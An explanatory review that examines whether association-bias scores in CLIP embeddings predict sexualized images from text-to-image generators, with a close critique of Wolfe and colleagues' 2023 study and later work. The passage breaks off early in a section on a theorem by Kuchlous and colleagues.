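# Whether association bias in embeddings predicts sexualized images from image generators

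## Association tests, image generators and what it means to predict

A text-to-image generator is a machine learning model that produces an image to match a written description, called the prompt. Several well-known generators, including Stable Diffusion, build on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns texts and images into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. The vector for a text or image is called its embedding.

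Researchers have found that in CLIP, embeddings of images of women tend to lie closer to those of sexual descriptions than embeddings of comparable images of men do. They have also found that image generators sometimes produce sexualized outputs, meaning images with nudity, undress, or a sexual pose or framing, from ordinary prompts that name a person, a job or a scene and contain no sexual request. This happens more with prompts about women and girls. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported both findings in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*. A natural interpretation is that the first finding explains the second, or is at least a warning sign for it.

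Association bias in embeddings could pass into the images a generator produces, in which case embedding scores might predict sexualized images. The scores could also carry little information about a generator's output, as many researchers have come to suspect of similar scores for language models. Or both biases could come from the same kind of captioned web images, in which case the score might track the outputs without contributing to them. To judge the evidence, one has to know what the score measures, where the embeddings enter a generator, and what would count as prediction, since the word covers at least four different claims.

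### How CLIP gets its embeddings

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, a text encoder and an image encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Each caption is the text that already accompanied the image, rather than a label written for training.

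Training runs in batches of N image-text pairs. For each batch, the encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. N of these similarities belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion mismatches.

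CLIP's text encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every position. CLIP then projects the vector at the end of the text into the space it shares with images. Association tests use this single vector, called the pooled embedding, whereas many generators use the whole sequence of token embeddings.

The objective rewards only the correct matching of captions and pictures. If sexual wording accompanies pictures of women more often than pictures of men in the training data, an encoder that places pictures of women slightly nearer to sexual wording will match better on average. The shift may extend to pictures in which nothing sexual appears. Because of this objective, a cosine in CLIP is, as Wolfe and colleagues point out, an unnormalized probability that the image and the text belong together. Since it is unnormalized, a cosine of 0.25 can be interpreted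 only by comparing it with the cosines of other candidate texts.

### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. Stable Diffusion has three main parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The denoiser, the largest part, learns to remove noise from latents.

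To train the denoiser, one takes a captioned image, compresses it to a latent z, adds a random amount of noise ε, and has the network estimate the noise from the noisy latent, the noise level t and the encoded caption. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here y is the caption, τ_θ the text encoder and ε_θ the denoiser. Generation runs the process in reverse. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on improving such generators, describes how the generator encodes the prompt, draws a latent of pure random noise, runs a fixed number of denoising steps and decodes the result. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains that in Stable Diffusion the denoiser receives the CLIP text encoding again at every step. A different random start gives a different image, so a prompt corresponds to a distribution of images,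 and sexualization has to be measured as a rate over many of them.

The encoded prompt enters through cross-attention layers. In each of these the denoiser computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q comes from the half-finished image and K and V come from the encoded prompt (the d under the root is a vector length and has nothing to do with the effect size below). Each location in the picture compares itself with each token, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes in a weighted mix of the tokens' contents. With a prompt about a cat and a bird, the layer's weights for "cat" concentrate where the cat is taking shape.

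K and V are the products of the prompt's vectors and two matrices that the denoiser learned from its own captioned training images. If the encoding of "a nurse" is associated with sexual vocabulary, that association affects the picture only as far as the denoiser has learned to respond to it. A denoiser trained on sexualized pictures of nurses could also produce more of them from an encoding without that association.

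Generators also differ in whether and how they use CLIP. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Wolfe and colleagues tested, uses CLIP's text encoder with its weights frozen. SDXL, a later member of the family (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), adds a second text encoder. VQGAN-CLIP, an older system, repeatedly changes the image to raise its CLIP similarity to the prompt. Because this process directly maximizes CLIP's cosine similarity, one would expect the association score to match the output more closely than in Stable Diffusion. A result from one of these two systems therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

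### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Intrinsic measures of bias use a model's embeddings and don't require running an application, while extrinsic measures use what an application produces, in this case images. An intrinsic test takes dozens of texts and pictures and a few minutes of computing. Extrinsic testing is slower because it requires thousands of generated images and a person or classifier to judge them. If intrinsic results predicted extrinsic ones, developers could use the quicker test to screen an encoder before building a generator around it.

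Most research on bias in generators is extrinsic, meaning that it measures bias in the generated images. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews 36 papers, most of which classify the people in generated images and report shares, such as the percentage of women among pictures of "a CEO". To classify them, researchers use human annotators, face classifiers, models that answer questions about pictures, and often CLIP itself.

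If CLIP both supplies the association score and labels the generated images, any bias in CLIP affects both measurements, so they may correlate even if the generator is unbiased. Some studies embed the generated images with CLIP and run an association test on them. The resulting score is extrinsic because it depends on the generator's outputs, though it is calculated in the same way as an intrinsic score.

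The survey also indicates how little evidence there is on sexualization. Of the 36 papers, 32 deal with gender, and 23 of those look at occupations. The survey lists only two under sexual or otherwise explicit content. Most of what researchers know about gender bias in image generators therefore concerns occupational stereotypes, such as whether managers are shown as men and hairdressers as women. A link between embedding bias and generated images that holds for these stereotypes may not hold for sexualization.

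### The association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the association test for word embeddings. The test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts, but it uses cosine similarities between word embeddings instead of reaction times. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment with 32 people. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) extended the test to images. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so a test can combine the two.

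The test takes four sets. X and Y are the targets, for example images of women and images of men. A and B are the attributes, for example sexual descriptions and descriptions of a profession. The association of a single target w is the difference between its average similarities to the two attribute sets:

$$s(w, A, B) = \mathrm{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

A positive s means that w lies closer to A. The effect size d then compares the two target groups:

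$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\mathrm{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

In an invented example, two images of women have s = 0.03 and 0.01, and two images of men have s = −0.01 and −0.03. The group means are 0.02 and −0.02, which differ by 0.04. The sample standard deviation of all four values is 0.0258, so d = 0.04 / 0.0258, or about 1.55.

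The usual convention for effect sizes, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, doesn't carry over directly to the 1.55 in the example. It comes from psychology, where the denominator is normally the spread *within* the groups. In the example that spread is 0.0141, and the conventional formula would give 2.83. The association test divides by the spread over both groups together, which includes the gap between them, and this limits how large the result can be. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove that the effect size d always lies between −2 and 2 if one uses the population standard deviation (which divides by n instead of n − 1). *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version, which the example also uses, and with four images that lowers the maximum to 1.73.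 Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warned against reading their effect sizes like those of a human experiment, because the "subjects" are words and not people.

Significance is calculated separately from effect size. One pools the two groups, splits the pool into equal halves in every possible way, and counts the share of splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Four images allow only six splits, and the observed split is the most extreme, so the p-value is one in six. An effect size of 1.55 can therefore be far from significant. With twenty images in each group there are more than a hundred billion splits, so the number of splits no longer keeps the p-value from being small.

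If we multiply every s in the example by ten, the women's images have 0.3 and 0.1, and the men's −0.1 and −0.3. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 0.0258 to 0.258, so d remains 1.55. This is because d measures how cleanly the groups separate relative to their overall spread, not how far apart the embeddings are. That is a problem for predicting images, because the denoiser works on the vectors themselves. A tenfold difference in how strongly embeddings lean towards sexual language might well affect the picture, but it would not change d.

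The effect size d does, however, react to things that may not matter. If the group means stay at 0.02 and −0.02 but the values move closer together, to 0.021 and 0.019 for the women and −0.021 and −0.019 for the men, the gap is still 0.04 but d rises to 1.73. Schröder and colleagues found something similar when they compared stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model. The effect size was lower for a selection of titles that separated the two groups clearly than for one in which the groups overlapped slightly. Very small word sets can make the result meaningless. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) describes a case in which d reaches its maximum of 2, in one direction or the other, whatever the target words are.

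An encoder can have a d of zero and still associate both women and men with sexual descriptions. If the women's images have s = 0.3 and 0.1 and the men's images have the same values, d is 0, yet every image leans towards the sexual descriptions. A generator built on such an encoder might sexualize everyone. Because d measures only the difference between women and men, it could at most predict a difference in outputs, not the overall level of sexualization.

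Comparing raw values of s is reasonable within one encoder but not between encoders, because the largest value s can take depends on how far apart the two attribute sets are in each encoder. Schröder and colleagues measured that distance for 25 pairs of gendered words in ten language models and found about 0.2 in one model and more than 1 in three others. An s of 0.1 is therefore half of the possible maximum in the first model and less than a tenth of it in the other three. The researchers conclude that the test is suited to confirming that a bias exists but not to measuring its size. That is a real handicap here, because predicting a rate requires knowing the size of the bias.

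There is also a version for a single target. It divides the association by the spread of that target's own similarities:

$$s'(w, A, B) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)}{\mathrm{std}_{x \in A \cup B} \cos(w, x)}$$

Suppose the prompt "a nurse at work" has cosines of 0.24 and 0.22 with two sexual texts and 0.20 and 0.18 with two texts about professions. The means differ by 0.04, the sample standard deviation is again 0.0258, and the score is 1.55. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) used this single-category test on a large scale in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* and found, among other things, that the language of the internet associates women with sexual content. The single-target score gives a number for each prompt, which some forms of prediction require, while the two-group d gives only one for the whole encoder.

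### Four things "predict" can mean

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues already used the word "predict". They scored 50 occupation names by how female their embeddings were, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each occupation, taken from US labor statistics. A similar comparison of 50 androgynous first names with census data gave a correlation of 0.84. These strong correlations show that association scores can carry real information about something outside the model, but the study compared them with population statistics, not with the output of an application.

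The nearest equivalent for image generators would be prediction *across prompts*. A researcher would write many ordinary prompts, compute a single-target score for each, generate a set of images from each with the same generator, and test whether prompts with higher scores have higher rates of sexualized output. Estimating these rates requires a good number of images per prompt. If a prompt's true rate is 10%, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 images and nearly 7 with 20. Prompts about women and prompts about men also have to be analyzed separately to learn whether the score distinguishes one prompt from another. If the researcher pools 50 of each, the correlation may be high merely because prompts about women have higher scores and higher rates of sexualized output.

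A weaker claim is that the score predicts differences *between groups of people*, so that the group the encoder associates more with sex is also the one the generator sexualizes more. The data are one association score and one sexualization rate per group. With only women and men, there is a single comparison, and the two measures would agree half the time by chance. A correlation coefficient adds nothing, because over two points it is always 1 or −1. The test becomes more informative if one crosses gender with age, ethnicity or nationality and checks whether a dozen groups fall in the same order in the embeddings and in the images.

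Someone who wants to choose an encoder, or to rank products by risk, needs prediction *across generators*. Each generator contributes one effect size for its encoder and one gap between its sexualization rates for women and for men, measured on the same prompts by the same judge. Testing many encoders is quite feasible. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models and correlated the results with the models' scores on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. Many of the correlations were significant, with sizes between 0.3 and 0.8. But the tests concerned pleasantness rather than sex, and the study compared them with accuracy rather than with the content of generated images. Nobody seems to have correlated a sexual-association score with sexualization rates,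 whether over many generators or over many prompts.

Generators that share a frozen text encoder also share its association score, so the score cannot predict differences between them. For example, two fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion could use the same encoder but differ in how often they depict women undressed.

All of this is correlation. The remaining sense is prediction *under intervention*, which means changing the encoder so that the association weakens, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether sexualized outputs become rarer. This requires access to the model's weights, the same prompts and random seeds before and after, and a control. The control is needed because a denoiser is trained on the output of one particular encoder, so almost any disturbance of that encoder could make the images worse, stranger or less human, and so perhaps less sexual. A suitable control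 is a second alteration of about equal size that leaves the sexual association in place. If both alterations reduce the rate of sexualized outputs equally, weakening the association explains little of the reduction.

A score can predict in one of these senses without predicting in the other. If the training data cause bias in both the embeddings and the images, the score may correlate with outputs across generators, but an intervention on the encoder may still do nothing. An intervention might also work well in one generator even though the correlation across generators is close to zero, because large differences in filters, fine-tuning and training images hide the encoder's effect. A developer who wants to know which encoder is riskier therefore needs different evidence from one who wants to know whether debiasing an encoder will help.

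### How many prompts or generators it takes

For the correlational senses one can work out in advance how much data a study needs. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level: if the true correlation is r, the study should have an 80% chance of finding one that differs significantly from zero. The calculation relies on the fact that arctanh r, a stretched version of the correlation coefficient, has an approximately normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Significance at the 5% level requires a distance of 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% power requires another 0.84. Together that makes 2.8, and solving for n gives

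$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\mathrm{arctanh}\, r}\right)^2 + 3$$

| True correlation r | Share of variance explained | Prompts or generators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 29 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 10 |

These numbers are modest for prompts. Eighty-five prompts with 100 images each make 8,500 images, which a university group could easily generate. Eighty-five generators with separately trained encoders would be hard to assemble. Ten would suffice only if the association score explained nearly two thirds of the variation in outputs, which seems unlikely because the encoder is only one of several components in a generator. The same formula also gives the weakest correlation that a sample of a given size can reliably detect, which is about 0.82 for nine generators and about 0.24 for 131, the number of models in the study by Ghate and colleagues.

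The formula underestimates the required number of observations for two reasons. It assumes that observations are independent, but generators that share encoders or training sets are not, and neither are near-identical prompts such as "a nurse" and "a photo of a nurse". It also takes r to be the correlation between the measured values, which noise in either measure pulls towards zero. If the true correlation is 0.5 and 70% of the variance in each measure is signal, the expected observed correlation is 0.35, and the required number rises from 29 to 62.

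An intervention study needs a different calculation because it compares two rates. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in one prompt's sexualized outputs, with the same power and significance level, requires about 200 images from each version of the generator. Generating these can be done in an afternoon, but altering the encoder's sexual association without altering much else is harder.

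## The 2023 study that linked sexual associations in CLIP to sexualized images

Much of the case for a connection between CLIP's associations and sexualized images comes from one study, which Wolfe and colleagues released in December 2022 and presented in 2023 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness. They started from the psychological concept of sexual objectification, which means treating a person as a body or body parts and disregarding their thoughts and feelings. If CLIP had learned this bias from the web, they expected it to associate emotions less with partly clothed women than with fully clothed ones, and sex more with professional women than with professional men. They also expected that image generators using CLIP would sexualize girls and women even when the prompt did not ask for it. They found evidence for all three predictions and concluded that models trained on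 web data learn to objectify women and pass the bias on to applications.

The study covers nine CLIP models. OpenAI built eight, and the ninth comes from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains models with the same method. The models are named after their image encoders. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 use vision transformers of different sizes, and models whose names begin with RN use an older type of network.

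### Emotions and clothing

The first experiment uses photographs from *The Sexual OBjectification and EMotion database* (Ruzzante, Monachesi and colleagues, 2021). Until then, most psychologists who studied objectification had used pictures from magazines or the internet, and critics had attributed one well-known result to differences in posture between the pictures. Ruzzante and colleagues photographed ten white professional models in a laboratory, both in a jumper and in underwear, with the same seat, lighting and background and without make-up. Each woman showed seven expressions in each outfit (neutral, and anger, sadness and happiness at low and high intensity), once with her hair loose and once with it tied back, which gives 10 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 280 pictures.

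For high-intensity anger, Wolfe and colleagues had 20 pictures of clothed women and 20 of the same women in underwear. They compared these with two sets of texts that differ by one word, for example "angry person" and "person". Each set has 30 texts, made by putting six such terms into five phrasings like "a photo of a ...". A positive effect size d means that adding the emotion word raises the text's similarity to the pictures more for the clothed women, or lowers it less.

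Seven of the nine models showed a significant positive effect for high-intensity anger, and six did for low-intensity anger. Most of these effects were large, between 0.7 and 1.4. For sadness, five models showed a significant effect at each intensity. Results for happiness were inconsistent. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that happy faces are so common in online photographs that CLIP treats happiness as the default, or that the word "happy" partly reflects the viewer's pleasure.

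They also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect its similarity to a text. For the clothed women, the average map covered only the face. For the women in underwear, it also covered the chest, even though the text was about an emotion.

Wolfe and colleagues then tested whether the bias affects an application. Antarctic Captions is a captioning system that uses CLIP to find phrases close to an image, has a language model write captions from them, and uses CLIP again to rank the results. The researchers had it write 1,000 captions for each photograph. Words for the woman's emotion appeared about half as often when she was in underwear, and words for anger appeared less than once per 1,000 captions.

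This is the study's closest match between an embedding score and an output. Both measurements use the same photographs, the same emotions and the same encoder, ViT-B/32, which had scored 1.09 and 1.12 for anger. A match is also easier to get here, because Antarctic Captions selects its phrases by the same cosine similarity that the association test measures.

The emotion test is well controlled because the photographs differ little except in clothing, but its result could have a more innocent explanation than objectification. CLIP learned from captions, and anyone who captions a picture of a woman in underwear will probably mention the underwear before her mood. CLIP would then associate such a picture less strongly with the word "angry", and might do the same for a man in swimming trunks. Wolfe and colleagues could not check this because no comparable set of photographs of men exists, which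 they list as a limitation. Because all the pictures show women, the emotion test cannot measure a difference between women and men, as their generation test does.

### Professions and sexual descriptions

The second association test does compare women with men. Wolfe and colleagues used 20 photographs of female scientists and 20 of male scientists, and collected similar sets of photographs of doctors and CEOs through web searches. They measured how close each picture was to six sexual descriptions, such as "person to kiss", and to six job titles from the person's field, such as "physicist" or "surgeon". Psychologists had found that people associate female scientists with sex more than they do male scientists, and the experiment tested CLIP for the same pattern.

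Eight of the nine models showed a significant effect in the expected direction for business, with d as high as 1.20. Seven did for medicine and three for science, where two more came close, with effects of 0.49 and 0.48.

The test behind these numbers subtracts similarity to job titles from similarity to sexual descriptions, so a high score can come from closeness to the sexual descriptions or distance from the job titles. Suppose, as an invented example, that pictures of female and male CEOs both have an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with the sexual descriptions, but the women's pictures have 0.24 with the job titles and the men's have 0.27. The difference is −0.04 for the women and −0.07 for the men, so d is positive. An occupational stereotype that links "CEO" more closely to men would be enough to produce this result. The published table gives only d, so one can't tell how much of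 each score comes from sexual association.

If the three versions of the test measured one underlying property, they should rank the nine models in the table in a similar order. The science and business scores have a correlation of 0.84, but the medicine scores correlate at −0.32 with science and −0.25 with business. With only nine models, those two negative correlations are indistinguishable from no relationship. Because the sexual descriptions are the same in all three versions, the disagreement must come from the job titles or the photographs. Anyone using these scores to predict a generator's behavior would first have to choose a profession, and the study gives no reason to prefer one.

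The photographs could explain part of this. Unlike the pictures in the emotion test, they come from the web, and nobody matched them for pose, lighting or facial expression. Hausladen and Knott (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, varied these features one at a time in synthetic faces and measured how CLIP's similarities to various descriptions changed. Facial expression affected the similarities more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. They warn that studies that don't control for such features may lead to wrong conclusions about bias. For example, if the female doctors in a search result smile more than the male ones, the measured gender difference will include the effect of smiling. With only 20 pictures per group, that effect could easily change a score.

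### The generated images

In the last experiment, Wolfe and colleagues tested two image generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with prompts that mentioned teenagers and contained no sexual request. With each generator, they made 100 images for girls and 100 for boys at each of seven ages, 2,800 in total. An NSFW classifier, a model that detects sexual content, sorted the images into five categories, three of which the researchers counted as sexualized.

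The classifier flagged up to 73% of the images of girls from VQGAN-CLIP and up to 40% of those from Stable Diffusion. For boys, the rate never exceeded 9% with either generator. These figures are the highest across seven ages, so they overstate the typical rate somewhat. The gap between girls and boys is far too large to be chance, because a rate of 40% in 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The rate for girls rose with age over most of the range in VQGAN-CLIP but showed no such trend in Stable Diffusion.

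A classifier that flags images of women more readily than images of men would show a gap even if both were equally sexualized. To test for this, two of the researchers labelled the 200 age-18 images from VQGAN-CLIP themselves before seeing the classifier's results.

| Images for age 18, VQGAN-CLIP | Classifier | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, sexualized | 47% | 75% | 88% |
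| Male, sexualized | 3% | 9% | 12% |

The classifier flagged fewer images than either human rater. It found a smaller gap between female and male images in percentage points, 44 compared with the raters' 66 and 76, but a larger ratio, about 16 to 1 compared with 7 or 8 to 1. The gap in VQGAN-CLIP's output is therefore real, at least at that age and by those raters' standards, but its size depends a good deal on who judges the images and whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio.

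Wolfe and colleagues report good agreement among the three judges. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.86. They calculated it from the female and male images combined, so judges who all flag many female images and few male ones will get a high alpha even if they often disagree about which female images are sexualized. The classifier's rate for girls also dropped from 73% to 47% between the last two ages, and this drop is unexplained. The researchers did not inspect images for ages under 18, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't say whether the images or the classifier's errors had changed.

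The 40% figure for Stable Diffusion has less support than the 73% figure for VQGAN-CLIP because nobody labelled the Stable Diffusion images by hand. A classifier's error rate on Stable Diffusion's more realistic images may be quite different from its error rate on VQGAN-CLIP's, many of which looked distorted or cartoonish.

### Comparing the two encoders with the two generators

Wolfe and colleagues infer that the bias in the embeddings propagates to the generated images. They reason partly that CLIP matches images with labels by cosine similarity, so an effect size also indicates how likely the bias is to affect CLIP's output. This argument is sensible for a system that chooses its output by cosine similarity, such as Antarctic Captions. Stable Diffusion, however, gives CLIP's text vectors to a separately trained denoiser, so the argument needs another step to apply to it.

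The study names the CLIP model that each generator uses, so one can put the association scores next to the rates of sexualized images.

| | VQGAN-CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
| Anger, high and low intensity | 1.09\*, 1.12\* | 0.26, 0.20 |
| Sadness, high and low intensity | 0.95\*, 1.42\* | 0.33, 0.20 |
| Happiness, high and low intensity | 0.22, 0.19 | −1.08\*, −0.43 |
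| Sex versus science | 0.60\* | −0.07 |
| Sex versus medicine | 0.37 | 1.11\* |
| Sex versus business | 1.03\* | 0.68\* |
| Highest rate for girls | 73% | 40% |

An asterisk marks a significant effect (p < 0.05).

Stable Diffusion's encoder, ViT-L/14, does fairly well on the emotion test. None of its effects for anger or sadness is significant, and its one significant effect is in the opposite direction, with high-intensity happiness closer to the women in underwear. A screen based on the emotion test would have passed this encoder, but the generator built on it still produced sexualized images of girls at several times the rate for boys. On the profession test, the encoder's results range from no association for science to the highest medicine score of all nine models.

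However, the lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that there is no effect. With 20 pictures per group, the standard error of d is about 0.3, so the 0.26 for anger is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. In these tables, an effect has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant. The pictures also show only ten different women, which makes the estimate even less certain.

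The comparison is consistent with bias carrying through from encoder to generator, but two generators can't yield a meaningful correlation. ViT-B/32 is higher than ViT-L/14 on eight of the nine scores, and VQGAN-CLIP, which uses ViT-B/32, also has the higher rate of sexualized images. However, the nine scores come from the same two encoders and overlapping sets of pictures, so they amount to a single comparison, which had an even chance of coming out this way. The two generators also differ in almost every respect. VQGAN-CLIP directly optimizes CLIP similarity, which could make its output more biased than Stable Diffusion's even if the encoders were identical.

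Another problem is that the association tests and the generation test measure different things. The emotion test compares women with other women, by clothing. The profession test uses pictures of adults at work. The generation test is about girls and boys, but no association test in the study measures whether CLIP places descriptions of girls closer to sexual language than descriptions of boys. This would have been simple to measure and much closer to what the generators received as input.

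For VQGAN-CLIP, the study does establish that the gap between girls and boys enters through CLIP, apart from random variation. The system's image network never receives the prompt, so replacing a prompt about a girl with one about a boy changes only the CLIP vector that the image has to match. This does not show that the measured effect sizes capture whatever in CLIP is responsible for the gap.

CLIP may not be the only thing that determines the overall rate. VQGAN-CLIP's image network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Large image datasets* (2020), an audit of such collections, ran the same type of classifier, with the same five categories, on ImageNet and found the highest scores in image classes where young women predominate. Because of this training, the network may produce sexualized pictures of women more readily than other pictures that would match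 the prompt equally well.

Wolfe and colleagues could have used the same tools to come closer to testing whether association scores predict sexualized images. They had scores for nine encoders, and VQGAN-CLIP can run with different CLIP models. They could have generated images with each of the nine encoders and kept the rest of the generator constant. Nine data points can reliably detect only a correlation above about 0.8, but they would have shown whether encoders with low scores produce noticeably fewer sexualized images.

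### Later studies

No one seems to have published a replication of the full set of experiments or a reply disputing the inference from embeddings to images. Later papers tend to cite the conclusion without qualification. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), for instance, describes the emotion test and reports that CLIP models learn and can amplify human-like biases. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues extended the research to 43 CLIP models in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, but they studied the impressions people form of faces, not sexualization.

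The finding about outputs is the best supported in the 2023 study, because several researchers have found similar gaps with other prompts and newer generators. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photographs of people and generated 50 images per prompt. Caliskan also co-wrote the earlier study, and both studies used classifiers from the same software library. The classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for "sexy", and the average was 0.26 for women, 0.10 for nonbinary people and 0.04 for men. Scores among women differed more by nationality: 0.77 for Venezuela, 0.62 for Mexico, 0.39 for India, 0.16 for the UK and 0.13 for Japan. The scores for Latin American women would have been higher if Stable Diffusion's filter had not blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela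 and Peru.

Ghosh and Caliskan generated images of women from 27 countries, which allows many more comparisons than women against men. They didn't run an association test on the encoder, but someone could compute an association score for each of the 27 prompts and check whether prompts with higher scores produced more sexualized images. With 27 points, this test could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.5. Ghosh and Caliskan used CLIP to measure how similar the generated images are to one another, and they acknowledge that CLIP's biases may have influenced those results.

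*Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (2024), by a different research group, studied images that turn out more harmful than their prompts. In its evaluation data, generated images of women were significantly more oversexualized than images of men. Violence did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.492), which suggests that the gap is specific to sexual content.

The gap has also persisted after changes in how developers prepare their training data. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts for a front photo of a man or woman with traits such as "intelligent" or "unhappy". Stable Diffusion 3.5's developers had used NSFW classifiers to filter its training data. With both versions, an NSFW classifier flagged images of women more often than images of men, and the researchers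 saw more bare skin in images of women regardless of the trait in the prompt. They concede that such classifiers may be biased against women.

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) complicates the pattern of images of women being more sexualized than images of men. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues generated 5,984 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model trained on images meant to be safe for work. The prompts described physical traits, from flattering to unflattering. Women and nonbinary users of social media then rated 1,200 of the images. About 22% contained explicit content. The raters judged the images of nonbinary people to be especially sexualized, and traits considered ugly, such as a wide nose, led to higher sexualization ratings whatever the gender in the prompt. A score that compares only women with men would miss both effects.

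Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) came closest to following up on CLIP's own contribution, in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*. Like VQGAN-CLIP, their method adjusts an image until CLIP scores it as a close match to the prompt. But it changes the pixels directly, without an image network, so ImageNet cannot be the source of any sexual content. They used the names of nine celebrities as prompts, made 100 images for each name and counted how many Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged. They repeated this with three CLIP models that have the same image encoder design but different training data. The results below are averages over the nine names.

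| Training data of the CLIP model | Five women, average flagged | Four men, average flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private dataset | 66% | 14% |
| LAION-400M | 37% | 11% |
| LAION-2B | 17% | 11% |

LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of captioned web images. The procedure was the same each time, so the differences between rows come from the CLIP models. The rate for women varies almost fourfold across the models, which supports the idea that the choice of encoder matters, at least for a method that optimizes CLIP similarity directly. The counts also vary widely by name, ranging from 9 to 94 for the five women with OpenAI's model.

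Kazemi and colleagues did not compute effect sizes, so we can only compare their rates with the scores from the 2023 study, and the two don't agree well. In the 2023 study, the OpenCLIP model scored higher than OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on anger and on all three profession tests, but in Kazemi and colleagues' study, the two models trained on LAION data had lower rates for women than ViT-B/16 did. The two studies used different OpenCLIP models, so this is only weak evidence that encoders may rank differently by score than by the images.

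Kazemi and colleagues looked at which words lie closest to some of the prompts in CLIP's embedding space. For the woman whose name led to 94 flagged images, many of the nearest words were sexual, as one would expect if embeddings predict outputs. But the filter also flagged all three images they made from the prompt "A beautiful landscape", even though the 20 words nearest that prompt, out of a list of nearly 12,000, were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "peaceful". Obscene words appeared only among those nearest the finished image. Either the filter misjudged some odd-looking pictures, or matching CLIP's vector introduced sexual content that was absent from the prompt's own associations.

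## The view that bias in the embeddings carries through to the image

The denoiser gets all its information about a prompt from the text encoder. If the encoder gives "a nurse" nearly the same vectors as "a female nurse", the denoiser can hardly treat the two prompts differently, even if its own training images were balanced. The same would hold if the encoder gave nearly the same vectors to an ordinary prompt about a woman and a sexual one. On this view, the bias that association tests find in CLIP passes into the images, as Wolfe and colleagues inferred, and the test scores should predict the outputs. Most of the research supporting this view concerns gender and occupations rather than sexualization.

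### A proof for nearly identical prompts

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, turned this reasoning into a theorem that rests on two assumptions. The first is that the denoiser responds smoothly to the prompt, meaning that if two prompt embeddings are a distance δ apart, the denoiser's outputs for them differ by at most Lδ at every moment of the process, where L is a constant. The second is that "man nurse" and "woman nurse" produce almost entirely different images.

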